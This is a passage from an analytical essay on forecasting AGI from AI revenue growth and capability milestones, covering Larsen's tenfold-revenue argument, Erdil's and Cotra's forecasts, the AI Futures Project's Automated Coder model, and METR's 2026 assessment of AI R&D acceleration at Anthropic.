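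Anthropic was still ahead of Larsen's trend in October, but its lead had shrunk from 70% to 19% in three months. Tenfold annual growth requires about 21% a month, and Anthropic averaged less than 8% a month over that period. To reach $100 billion by the end of December, it would need to grow 11% in each of the last two months, a little less than it achieved in October. Booked revenue is almost certain to grow tenfold in 2026, because that needed only another $12.7 billion in the fourth quarter, and the third quarter had brought in $17 billion.

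Larsen's trend is much harder to sustain over the next two years. Anthropic would book about $3.9 trillion during 2028, as its run rate climbed from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. This is about 20 times the company's own target for the year. Investors don't seem to expect such growth either. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* (2026) reports the price they paid in November, which values the entire company at less than half of that one year's revenue. They were not pricing in tenfold growth, though they may have been wrong, or may have doubted that shareholders would get to keep such profits.

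A critic of Larsen's argument also compared the growth it implies for Anthropic with projections for OpenAI. If OpenAI's revenue followed projections, it would be about $250 billion at the end of 2027, when Anthropic's would be $1 trillion, and $800 billion a year later, when Anthropic's would be $10 trillion. If both companies' compute grew as projected, OpenAI could make enormous profits by selling its compute to Anthropic. Such a market is possible but would be strange, which is one more reason to think that a single company's tenfold growth is a poor guide to the industry.

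### Whether enormous revenue requires AGI

Larsen's argument relies on the claim that enormous revenue requires AGI. People often confuse this with the claim that AGI would bring enormous revenue, which is easier to defend. Kokotajlo thinks a company with AGI would quickly reach $1 trillion a year in revenue, then $10 trillion, then $100 trillion. There could be exceptions, especially under Larsen's definition. For example, a lab might use a new model to speed up its own research for months before selling it. During those months, the lab would have AGI, but its revenue would still come from older models.

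Kokotajlo also defends the reverse claim, although he finds it trickier. He argues that Anthropic could earn $10 trillion a year only if it deployed Claude across practically the whole economy and customers found it extremely valuable. If Claude still lacked some major human skill, he says, it couldn't do the jobs that need that skill, and revenue would stay below $10 trillion.

Critics described two ways revenue could reach that level without AGI. AI might take over much desk work while robots remained poor at skilled manual work. An AI could also be better than almost any human expert in some professions and mediocre at everything else. One critic guessed that the world already spends around $10 trillion on services such as engineering, medical advice and law. A dominant supplier of AI for those fields might capture much of that sum, even if its models were poor at writing comedy or improving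 AI.

Whether these cases are counterexamples depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI must be able to do physical work, weak robots are a clear counterexample, because revenue could reach $10 trillion before robots are good enough. They don't matter under Larsen's definition, which concerns only AI research. The narrow expert is a counterexample under his definition too, but only if it is bad at research. That seems less likely, since AI companies have strong reasons to train their models for research, and coding is already among the most profitable uses.

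The claim also weakens if revenue takes longer to reach the threshold. Kokotajlo conceded that models not much better than today's might earn $10 trillion after spreading through the economy for another decade. Reaching that figure from Anthropic's October run rate would take growth of only about 62% a year. Another critic asked whether tractors would have counted as AGI to people in the Middle Ages, since modern farming produces so much more than theirs. Over a long enough period, ordinary technologies can produce more than the whole economy that existed before them, so a threshold set as a share of today's output becomes less meaningful.

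Kokotajlo therefore suggested limiting the argument to the next few years. If Anthropic or OpenAI earned $10 trillion a year by 2029, slightly better versions of current models could not explain it, because companies would have had too little time to build products around them, reorganise industries and drive out slower competitors. An AI that could take over a professional's job would not need all that preparation. Even if "by 2029" means the end of that year, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 4.6-fold annually to reach that figure.

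This narrower claim is much more convincing, but it treats the speed of revenue growth, as well as the amount of revenue, as evidence for AGI. A forecaster who expects AI companies to earn $10 trillion in 2036 can't use the claim, and one who expects them to earn that much by 2029 is already assuming something that probably requires AGI.

### The circularity objection

For this reason, several critics called Larsen's argument circular. One parodied it with a puppy that had doubled in size within weeks. If that trend continued, the puppy would soon outgrow Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books. Only a mutant could grow that large, so the puppy must be a mutant. Nobody would accept this conclusion, because we have much better reason to think that the puppy will stop growing.

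The objection holds if revenue can reach $10 trillion by the end of 2028 only after someone builds AGI. Every future in which the trend continues that far then includes AGI. A forecaster who judges how likely the trend is to continue must already have judged how likely AGI is, and can't count the trend's expected continuation as separate evidence for AGI. Another critic said he already believed the trend would break without AGI, so telling him that an unbroken trend means AGI only restates his belief.

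Larsen's argument is still logically valid, but it won't persuade anyone who disagrees with him about when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in twenty years will reject the growth premise for that reason.

Defenders of the argument answered that critics should explain why growth will stop. Experience gives a strong reason to expect puppies to stop growing, but AI revenue has no equally obvious limit. The parody's author agreed with this distinction. But he thought that any evidence that Anthropic will take over much of the economy must also be evidence that it will develop AGI, and that Larsen should present that evidence directly.

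Another defender blamed the word "AGI" and argued that, without it, Larsen is claiming that Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a couple of years if revenue keeps growing at its current rate. The critic accepted this version. It avoids the circularity and makes clear what the growth would mean, but it leaves open how likely the growth is.

Some reasons to expect growth, such as signed contracts, chip orders and the number of new customers, don't depend on any opinion about AGI. Someone might use them to estimate future revenue without noticing what the estimate implies about AI. Larsen's argument can help that person find an inconsistency in their beliefs, which is easier to see when the beliefs are stated as probabilities.

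Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI by the end of 2028 is 90% likely if the tenfold trend continues until then. The overall probability of AGI must be at least as high as the probability that the trend continues and AGI arrives:

P(AGI) ≥ P(AGI if the trend continues) × P(trend continues)

Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance can therefore give the trend at most 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%. If the same person looks at Anthropic's sales and gives the trend 30%, the two estimates conflict, because a 30% chance of the trend implies at least a 27% chance of AGI (0.30 × 0.90). Either the AGI estimate must rise or the trend estimate must fall. The calculation doesn't show which, so optimists and sceptics can both use it.

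Even 11% is a high estimate, because it assumes that AGI arrives only if the trend continues. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving by then even with slower growth, a person who gave AGI a 10% chance overall could give the trend only about a 6% chance of continuing.

### What another year of fast growth would show

The objection applies only to growth that a forecaster expects. Growth that has actually happened is evidence in the ordinary way, because it was more likely in some possible futures than in others. Suppose someone gives the trend a 10% chance of continuing to the end, and another year of fast growth then takes place. That year was certain if the trend is going to continue. Suppose it was 40% likely if the trend is going to break at some point. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

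0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.10 / 0.46, or about 22%.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the same person gave AGI a 10% chance at the start, and a 90% chance if the trend continues. After one good year, their estimate for AGI would rise to about 20%. The year would roughly double the probabilities of both AGI and the trend continuing, but the person would still expect the trend to break.

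The result depends heavily on how often fast growth occurs in futures where it doesn't last. The table varies that frequency and assumes the same chance of a fast year each time.

| Chance of a fast year if the trend will break | Belief in the trend after one fast year | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 74% |
| 40% | 22% | 41% |
| 80% | 12% | 15% |

OpenAI's history suggests that a slowdown can easily follow a year of fast revenue growth. According to You and Bye, GPT-3 earned the company at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised its revenue more than tenfold, to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, but growth fell to threefold in 2024. You and Bye think the boom in coding agents, which began around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, might slow in the same way. They still regard each further year of very fast growth as important evidence about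 where AI is heading.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how fast revenue grows. Tripling in 2027 would be impressive, but it would fall short of Larsen's trend, under which Anthropic's revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of that year. Another tenfold increase would be far stronger evidence, because a company has few ways to grow from $100 billion to $1 trillion in twelve months without a major advance in what it sells.

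*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) goes further in defence of revenue trends, arguing that a conservative forecast should give more weight to benchmark and revenue trends than to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert surveys. The trends could break, but the essay denies that expecting them to break is the cautious view. Yarrow Bouchard replied in a comment that the revenue growth so far is compatible with several explanations. Bouchard's point favours the bottom row of the table. Both can be partly right, because a trend may be the best single guide to next year's revenue and still be weak evidence about AGI.

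### Lifland's objections to a straight line

Kokotajlo once tried a simpler forecast, extending the growth trend in AI revenue until revenue made up most of the world economy, which put AGI in the early 2030s. He trusted this forecast less than his group's model of AI progress. His colleague Eli Lifland agreed and explained his own reasons.

Lifland first asked whose revenue to extrapolate, since the date depends on the company. On current figures, for example, Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion in December 2028 if it grew tenfold a year. OpenAI's would get there in mid-2031 if it started from $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and grew at its earlier rate of 3.2 times a year. Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $96 billion is about $385 billion a year. If that doubled annually, it would reach $10 trillion in spring 2031, but few people would treat Nvidia's sales as a direct sign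 of AGI.

Lifland's most important objection was to the assumption that revenue will keep multiplying by a constant factor each year, forming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He called this a really bad assumption. A startup's growth usually slows a lot as its revenue increases, so he thinks forecasters should expect a slowdown by default. They could try to estimate it from the history of similar companies, but no company's revenue has ever grown to the size of the world economy, so that method would imply that AGI never arrives. Lifland argues that forecasters can do better only by considering what AI will be able to do, which is the question that extrapolating revenue was supposed to avoid.

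Supporters of revenue extrapolation also claim that revenue has a clearer threshold for AGI than benchmarks do, because we can compare revenue with world output. Lifland thought METR's time horizon was about as good in this respect, and perhaps a bit better, though both were hugely uncertain.

Another participant agreed that most successful startups slow down after a short burst and suggested treating the exceptions as evidence. Most companies don't keep dramatically improving their products once they have found a market. If AI companies were still doubling their revenue each year when it reached around $100 billion, that would suggest either that existing models are more valuable than they seem or that the companies keep producing better ones. On this view, revenue is useful for checking a forecast as the years pass, even if it can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

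### Revenue as a function of capability

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added revenue to its forecasting model in a way that answers part of Lifland's objection. Revenue in the model depends on AI capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and time affects revenue only through changes in capability. The model's milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AC is narrower than AGI and comes earlier, under most definitions of AGI.

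The project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If R₀ is the leading developer's revenue today and E₀ is today's ECI, the revenue R at a later score E is

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15).

The forecasters extend this curve and guess how much the leading developer would be earning when it first had an AC. That gives them an ECI score for the milestone, and the rest of the model predicts when AI will reach it. ECI was rising by about 15 points a year, so the formula taken literally would have revenue growing tenfold a year, the same as Larsen's premise. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow soon and used a current rate of five to seven times a year. At 15 points a year, that means revenue grows tenfold for every 18 to 21 points.

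This method improves on Larsen's when capability growth changes, because Larsen's extrapolates from dates alone. Suppose revenue grows sixfold in a year in which ECI rises by 15 points. If a shortage of new data centres cut the rise to 10 points, revenue would grow about 3.3-fold. If AI sped up research so that ECI rose by 20 points, revenue would grow about 11-fold.

The AI Futures Project admits that the formula leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as profit margins and the share of compute that serves customers. Revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI even if these stayed constant. The formula also omits diffusion, so it may attribute revenue from wider use to better models.

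The tenfold figure also seems to reflect Anthropic's growth more than that of the leading company. OpenAI led at the end of 2023 with a run rate of $2 billion, and Anthropic led at the end of July 2026 with $65 billion, so the leader's revenue grew about 3.9-fold a year. Anthropic's own growth was faster because part of it was catching up. The leader's rate is below even the project's reduced rate of five to seven, and Anthropic's growth from July to October was slower still.

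An error in the revenue guessed for an AC has a fairly small effect on the forecast when revenue is growing fast. At sixfold annual growth, a guess that is ten times too high delays the forecast by about 15 months. The delay would be longer if growth were slower. The authors give revenue less weight than coding uplift, their estimate of how much AI speeds up software engineers, partly because it is clearer what uplift an AC would provide.

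### Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil also considered revenue the most reliable trend to extend, but he reached a much later date. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he forecast when AI would fully automate all the jobs that people can do from home. He used Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes accounts every quarter and sells chips to large technology companies as well as AI labs.

Erdil set the threshold at the wages paid worldwide for work that people can do from home. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and these jobs account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing by the same factor each year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years,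 around 2032 or 2033.

Erdil thought a constant growth rate was unrealistic. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by a roughly fixed $20 billion each quarter, and extending that straight line would put the automation of remote work centuries away. He considered this far too pessimistic and chose a path between the two, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

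Seven doublings would take revenue from $156 billion to $20 trillion. If each takes a year, the total is seven years. If the first takes a year and the growth rate then falls by 30% with every doubling, the total is about 26 years. If the rate halves with every doubling, as it does when revenue rises by a fixed amount each year, the total is 127 years. Erdil says the exact figure of 30% isn't essential, because any slowdown of this kind would support a forecast of several decades. He gave full automation of remote work about a 30% chance within ten years and put his median at about 20 years.

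His main historical example was the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth then slowed by a factor of ten, and by 2025 revenue had doubled at most twice more after adjusting for inflation. Internet companies still became an enormous industry, but extending the 1990s trend would have greatly overestimated their revenue.

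Nvidia has since done better than Erdil expected. Its quarterly revenue doubled in the year to July 2026, so annualised revenue rose by almost $50 billion a quarter, more than twice the fixed amount he had observed. Nvidia is therefore close to the constant-growth path, and a forecaster who shared his assumptions should now give automation by 2035 a probability somewhat above 30%. These results don't refute his general expectation of a slowdown, because internet revenue also grew at an undiminished rate until shortly before it slowed.

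Erdil also estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, and that this had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, even though models had improved enormously. This observation has held up better. The industry's revenue of about $175 billion in June 2026, divided by the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, comes to less than $9,000 each. Anthropic earned more from its compute during 2026, but for the industry as a whole, revenue seems to have grown because companies installed more chips. This weakens the case for using revenue growth to measure how close AI is to AGI.

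A commenter on the essay objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, which can rise even if AI replaces no workers. The $20 trillion threshold could also be too high, because it assumes that employers would pay as much for AI as they now pay in wages. If competition pushed the price down to a tenth of those wages, AI could do all remote work while its suppliers earned only $2 trillion a year, and a forecaster relying on the threshold would recognise the change too late.

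## Capability thresholds as forecasts of growth

Larsen and Erdil used revenue to estimate a date for AGI. Other forecasters start from a capability threshold and estimate how reaching it would affect growth.

To use AGI to predict growth, forecasters need a definition precise enough that people could later agree whether AI had met it, an estimate of when that will happen, and an account of what it would do to growth. A forecast can be wrong about growth even if the date is right. Suppose someone predicts AGI in 2030 and a tenfold rise in AI revenue the year after. If AGI arrives on time but chipmakers can only double their output, revenue may fall far short.

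### Four milestones

The table compares AGI with the Automated Coder (AC) and two other narrower milestones. The superhuman AI researcher comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Expected effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Be worth more to the leading AI company, for coding, than all its human software engineers | Faster AI research, then better products |
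| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | Much faster AI research |
| AI for all white-collar work | Do every desk job as well as the people who hold it, at a competitive price | Direct sales to almost every employer |
| AGI | Match people at nearly all cognitive work | Both faster research and direct sales |

An AC would add little revenue by itself, because the engineers at one company earn a tiny fraction of the $40 trillion that Anthropic attributes to knowledge workers. Forecasters care about an AC because it could speed up the development of better models, although people would still have to decide which experiments were worth running. A superhuman AI researcher would make those decisions too, so it should speed up progress more. Neither would necessarily be able to run a law firm's accounts or negotiate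 a contract.

All four thresholds are hard to check. No AI company will ever have to choose between its engineers and its AI, so outsiders could only infer that an AC existed. AI that did all white-collar work would eventually change employment figures, but only after employers had adopted it. Tests of the models are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

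### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known early forecast of this kind in 2020, in a draft report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Her threshold was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated when a developer could afford to train it.

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take if it used the methods of 2020. She built a probability distribution from comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 operations. The highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41. She put most of the probability between these extremes, largely on estimates for training a neural network comparable to a brain.

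She then estimated what a developer could afford each year:

affordable effective compute = spending × calculations per dollar × gain from better algorithms.

Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of US output. The probability that transformative AI was affordable by a given year was the share of her distribution over training compute requirements that fell below the amount of compute affordable that year. That probability passed 50% around 2050. The date therefore depended on three extrapolated trends as well as the threshold.

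Cotra's extrapolation of algorithmic progress was the least accurate. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over five years, halving every 30 months makes training four times as efficient, while halving every eight months makes it about 180 times as efficient. Her guess about spending seems to have been much closer. Errors in growth rates can shift the forecast date of a distant threshold by many years. If a threshold requires ten billion times today's effective compute, reaching it takes 21 years at threefold annual growth and nine years at twelvefold growth.

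In 2022, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she now pictured a lower bar for transformative AI. The change therefore reflects a different definition as well as faster progress. Her original median could still turn out to be right, but it looks late compared with most forecasts that now attract attention. A reader who trusted it in 2020 would have underestimated how quickly models would improve.

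### Dating the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project now avoids the question of how much compute a brain-like system needs. Its favoured method for AC extends the trend in coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives software engineers no help, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one, which they expect to grow roughly exponentially. If U₀ is the uplift today, U₁ is the uplift at which an AC exists, and d is the doubling time, then

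time until AC = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)).

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that it would be 20 at AC, and that uplift minus one would double every five months. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, so AC would arrive about 21 months later, in May 2028. If each doubling took 3.5 months, AC would arrive after 15 months, in November 2027.

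The result is not very sensitive to today's uplift. If uplift minus one is half as large as Kokotajlo thinks, AC comes only one doubling time later. The table repeats the calculation for several starting points and adds a one-year doubling time for comparison.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | April 2030 | mid-2035 |
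| 1.6 | January 2028 | September 2028 | August 2031 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | November 2030 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | April 2029 |

The uplift required for AC also matters little at these speeds. The project's full model puts it at 32 in the median case, and using that value would delay Kokotajlo's date by less than four months. The doubling time matters much more, and the evidence for its value is poor.

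Most of that evidence comes from asking people at Anthropic how much AI helps them. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February 2026 the company's researchers gave a median estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Claude Mythos, the average estimate was four times. The AI Futures Project used a rise in this multiplier from 1.25 to 4 over seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's usual rate of progress, the forecasters treated it as if it had come out later, when a model that good would have been on trend, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because he respects the judgement of Lifland and of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who both think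 growth is slower.

People probably exaggerate their own uplift. Todd points out that the Anthropic survey was informal and that heavy users of AI were more likely to answer. He also cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Greenblatt estimated that labour productivity had actually risen about 1.6-fold. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk.

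METR's own experiment has the opposite bias. It measured speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR (2026) warned in February that the new data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the sample probably missed the developers AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

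Kokotajlo counters that a constant exaggeration would not affect the doubling time. If staff always report three times the true value of uplift minus one, the reported values are too high but still grow at the true rate. However, the exaggeration may have grown as enthusiasm for coding agents spread, or as people started giving AI tasks that they wouldn't otherwise have done.

A wider survey gives a slower trend. In METR (2026), published in May, AI users estimated that the tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The gain (the multiplier minus one) took about seven months to double in the first year and would take 20 months at the rate expected for the second. With a doubling time of 20 months and Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, AC would arrive in late 2033. The value of work isn't the same as coding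 speed, and the same people reported a speedup of 3, but their answers suggest that even users who feel a large benefit don't all expect it to keep compounding.

Counting code measures output without relying on self-reports. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The assumption about quality is hard to accept without evidence, because an AI can easily write long code for a small problem.

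The evidence supports an uplift between 1.5 and 3 but is much less informative about how fast it is rising. The forecast also assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and a successful agreement to do so would delay AC even if every other estimate were right.

### Thresholds that AI has already passed

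The revenue jumps that You and Bye attribute to ChatGPT and to coding agents offer a test of whether new abilities change revenue growth at all.

The timing fits in both cases. Anthropic's run rate grew by about 20% a month during 2025. After the release of Claude Opus 4.5 late that year, growth rose to roughly 45% a month between January and early April 2026. It fell to about 22% a month by the end of July and to less than 8% over the next three months. If a new ability caused the jump, it raised the growth rate for only a few months, although the added revenue remained.

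But ChatGPT was a new product as well as a more capable AI. OpenAI had been selling programmers access to the GPT-3 family of models since 2020. In November 2022, ChatGPT let anyone use such a model by typing into a free web page. GPT-4 followed four months later, so we can't use the revenue figures to separate the effect of a better model from that of a better interface.

Most of the revenue growth in the coding boom went to Anthropic. By early April 2026, Anthropic's run rate was a little over $30 billion, more than triple its level at the start of the year. OpenAI's was about $25 billion, up only a fifth. If AI in general had passed a threshold in coding, we would expect OpenAI to benefit too, since it also sold coding agents. The gap suggests that much of the jump came from Anthropic having a better product. Anthropic was also buying far more compute, which let it serve customers it might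 otherwise have turned away.

Analysts can also find a threshold to explain any jump after it happens. The explanation is more convincing if somebody named the ability beforehand. *AI 2027* partly did this, describing early 2026 under the heading "Coding Automation" a year in advance. That makes the threshold explanation more credible for coding agents than for ChatGPT, but one successful prediction doesn't establish how much revenue each new ability will bring.

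### METR's study of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to examine whether AI was already speeding up its own development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The researchers wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change AI had caused, and whether anything would soon slow their progress.

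Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and records of how much code its teams produced. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of this material along with its main findings. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

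METR judged overall that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The clearest numerical evidence came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

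Training compute kept growing, but METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October, though other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Infobae reports that METR put AI's share at about 80%, with much uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. With the same share, the figure would be 1.24 times at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 times at the top.

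Anthropic's staff mostly used AI as an assistant and did not leave it to do research alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's speed is not the same as the company's.

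The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but his agreement adds little independent support, since Anthropic supplied the data and was about to sell shares. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its work, but it relies on them for access.

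Some critics question how METR interpreted the remaining data. Claude Mythos belonged to a larger class of models than the Opus series. If its size caused a one-time jump in scores, a line drawn through the models before and after it would look steeper even if progress were otherwise steady. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits METR's graph quite well, but a jump alone does not. This explanation still includes an acceleration, though a smaller one. The difference matters for forecasts because forecasters should not expect the jump to recur every year.

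In reply to the simpler version of this criticism, Zvi says that public models alone might show a single step, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. METR's estimate does rely heavily on those unreleased models. Anthropic had published a speedup of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's later figure was higher because it included newer internal models. Only a few models contribute to that difference, and a company may choose which ones to finish and test.

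METR also acknowledges that its measure covers tasks whose results are easy to grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's concern that progress on messier work might be slower. Similarly, the three measures on which Epoch AI detected acceleration in its own data mostly concerned programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes it easier for developers to train models. Infobae reports METR's further caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

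A moderate acceleration at Anthropic seems likely despite these problems. Even dprkay's alternative gives a factor above 1.6, and METR reached a similar conclusion after seeing evidence it could not publish. How much of the acceleration is due to AI is less certain, because no one can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results may speed it up further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this process would keep accelerating. The answer depends on the product of the elasticities of each link in a feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

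In a simplified version, suppose AI capability gets an extra boost of 10%. If the product of the elasticities is 0.5, that boost leads to another of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, with the boosts shrinking toward zero and adding up to 20%. If the product is 1.2, the first boost leads to another of 12%, then 14.4%, and each round is larger than the last. The process sustains itself if the product is above 1.

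Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the feedback was below that level, though it appeared to be getting stronger. Their paper came out seven weeks before METR's report, and Cunningham works at METR. The two results are compatible because AI can double the pace of research while the feedback stays too weak to produce further doublings without more chips, staff or money.

METR found no significant limit from algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the limits had changed several times during the study. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the study should substantially shorten forecasts of when AI will automate AI research, but raise the probability of a self-sustaining loop only moderately.

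Davidson separates the loop into links. He thinks the link from better AI to more useful research labour is strong, because AI had increased that labour more than he expected. The next link is how much extra labour helps if the number of chips for experiments stays fixed. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that a shortage of compute would block nearly all gains from labour. But a shortage could still start to matter later, and the value of some algorithms may only become clear in larger training runs.

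The same uncertainty affects estimates of how an AC would change growth. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the pace of research is proportional to labour productivity raised to a constant power, and that AI has raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. If staff are right that they are 12 times as productive, the power is about 0.24, and an AC with an uplift of 20 would raise the pace to twice its old level, only 13% faster than today. If they are really only twice as productive, the power is about 0.85, and the same AC would raise the pace to almost 13 times its old level.

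This calculation treats coding uplift as if it were productivity in all research, and the power would probably fall as experiments ran short of chips. But it shows that forecasters who agree on the date of AC can still disagree enormously about what follows. It also shows that the highest survey answers don't support the most dramatic forecasts, because if people really are 12 times as productive and progress has only doubled, something other than labour must already be limiting progress.

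### When the threshold is not a single point

Critics of threshold forecasts object that AGI may not arrive at a single moment. AI might surpass experts at programming years before it could manage a small office. Narrower milestones only reduce this problem, as a disagreement about Anthropic's threshold shows.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 using one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading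 the later report, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

The company and its reviewers had access to much of the same data but couldn't clearly establish whether it had passed a threshold defined for that purpose. That uncertainty may not matter much for a growth forecast, because research hardly changes when the speedup goes from 1.97 to 2.03. In the AI Futures Project's model, uplift also rises continuously and AC is one point on the curve, so progress speeds up well before AC arrives and doesn't jump suddenly when it does.

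### From capability to revenue

A new ability may also take years to affect revenue. METR's estimate depended partly on unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October 2026 and couldn't bring in revenue from customers until they went on sale. Cunningham and colleagues describe a longer-lasting gap, in which AI improves more at research benchmarks than at the broader tasks that businesses pay for.

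Existing customers can switch to a better model within days, which is why models less than six months old brought in most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Replacing part of an insurance company's staff takes much longer, because the company has to change its procedures, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If AC arrives in May 2028, the better models it helps build go on sale a year later, and large employers need two more years to adopt them, most of the extra revenue would appear in 2031. Revenue growth could therefore keep slowing in 2029 even if the threshold forecast was exactly right.

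Revenue can also grow quickly without models crossing a new capability threshold. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, after the first ChatGPT boom and before coding agents took off. Gradually better models, more users and more chips could be enough to explain that growth. So a forecaster can expect revenue to triple again without believing that AGI or an AC is close.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as before, yet the company's revenue run rate grew more slowly from August to October than at any time since the start of 2025. Unreleased models, competition from OpenAI and slow adoption could each explain part of this difference. Someone who learned in July that Anthropic's research was about to reach twice its old pace, and raised their autumn revenue forecast because of it, would have been wrong.

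## Whether today's spending depends on AGI

Companies that build data centres plan to spend far more than AI currently earns. Wachter and Wachter estimate that five companies' capital spending will rise from $755 billion in 2026 to about $1.09 trillion in 2027. Some people conclude that only AGI could repay sums like these.

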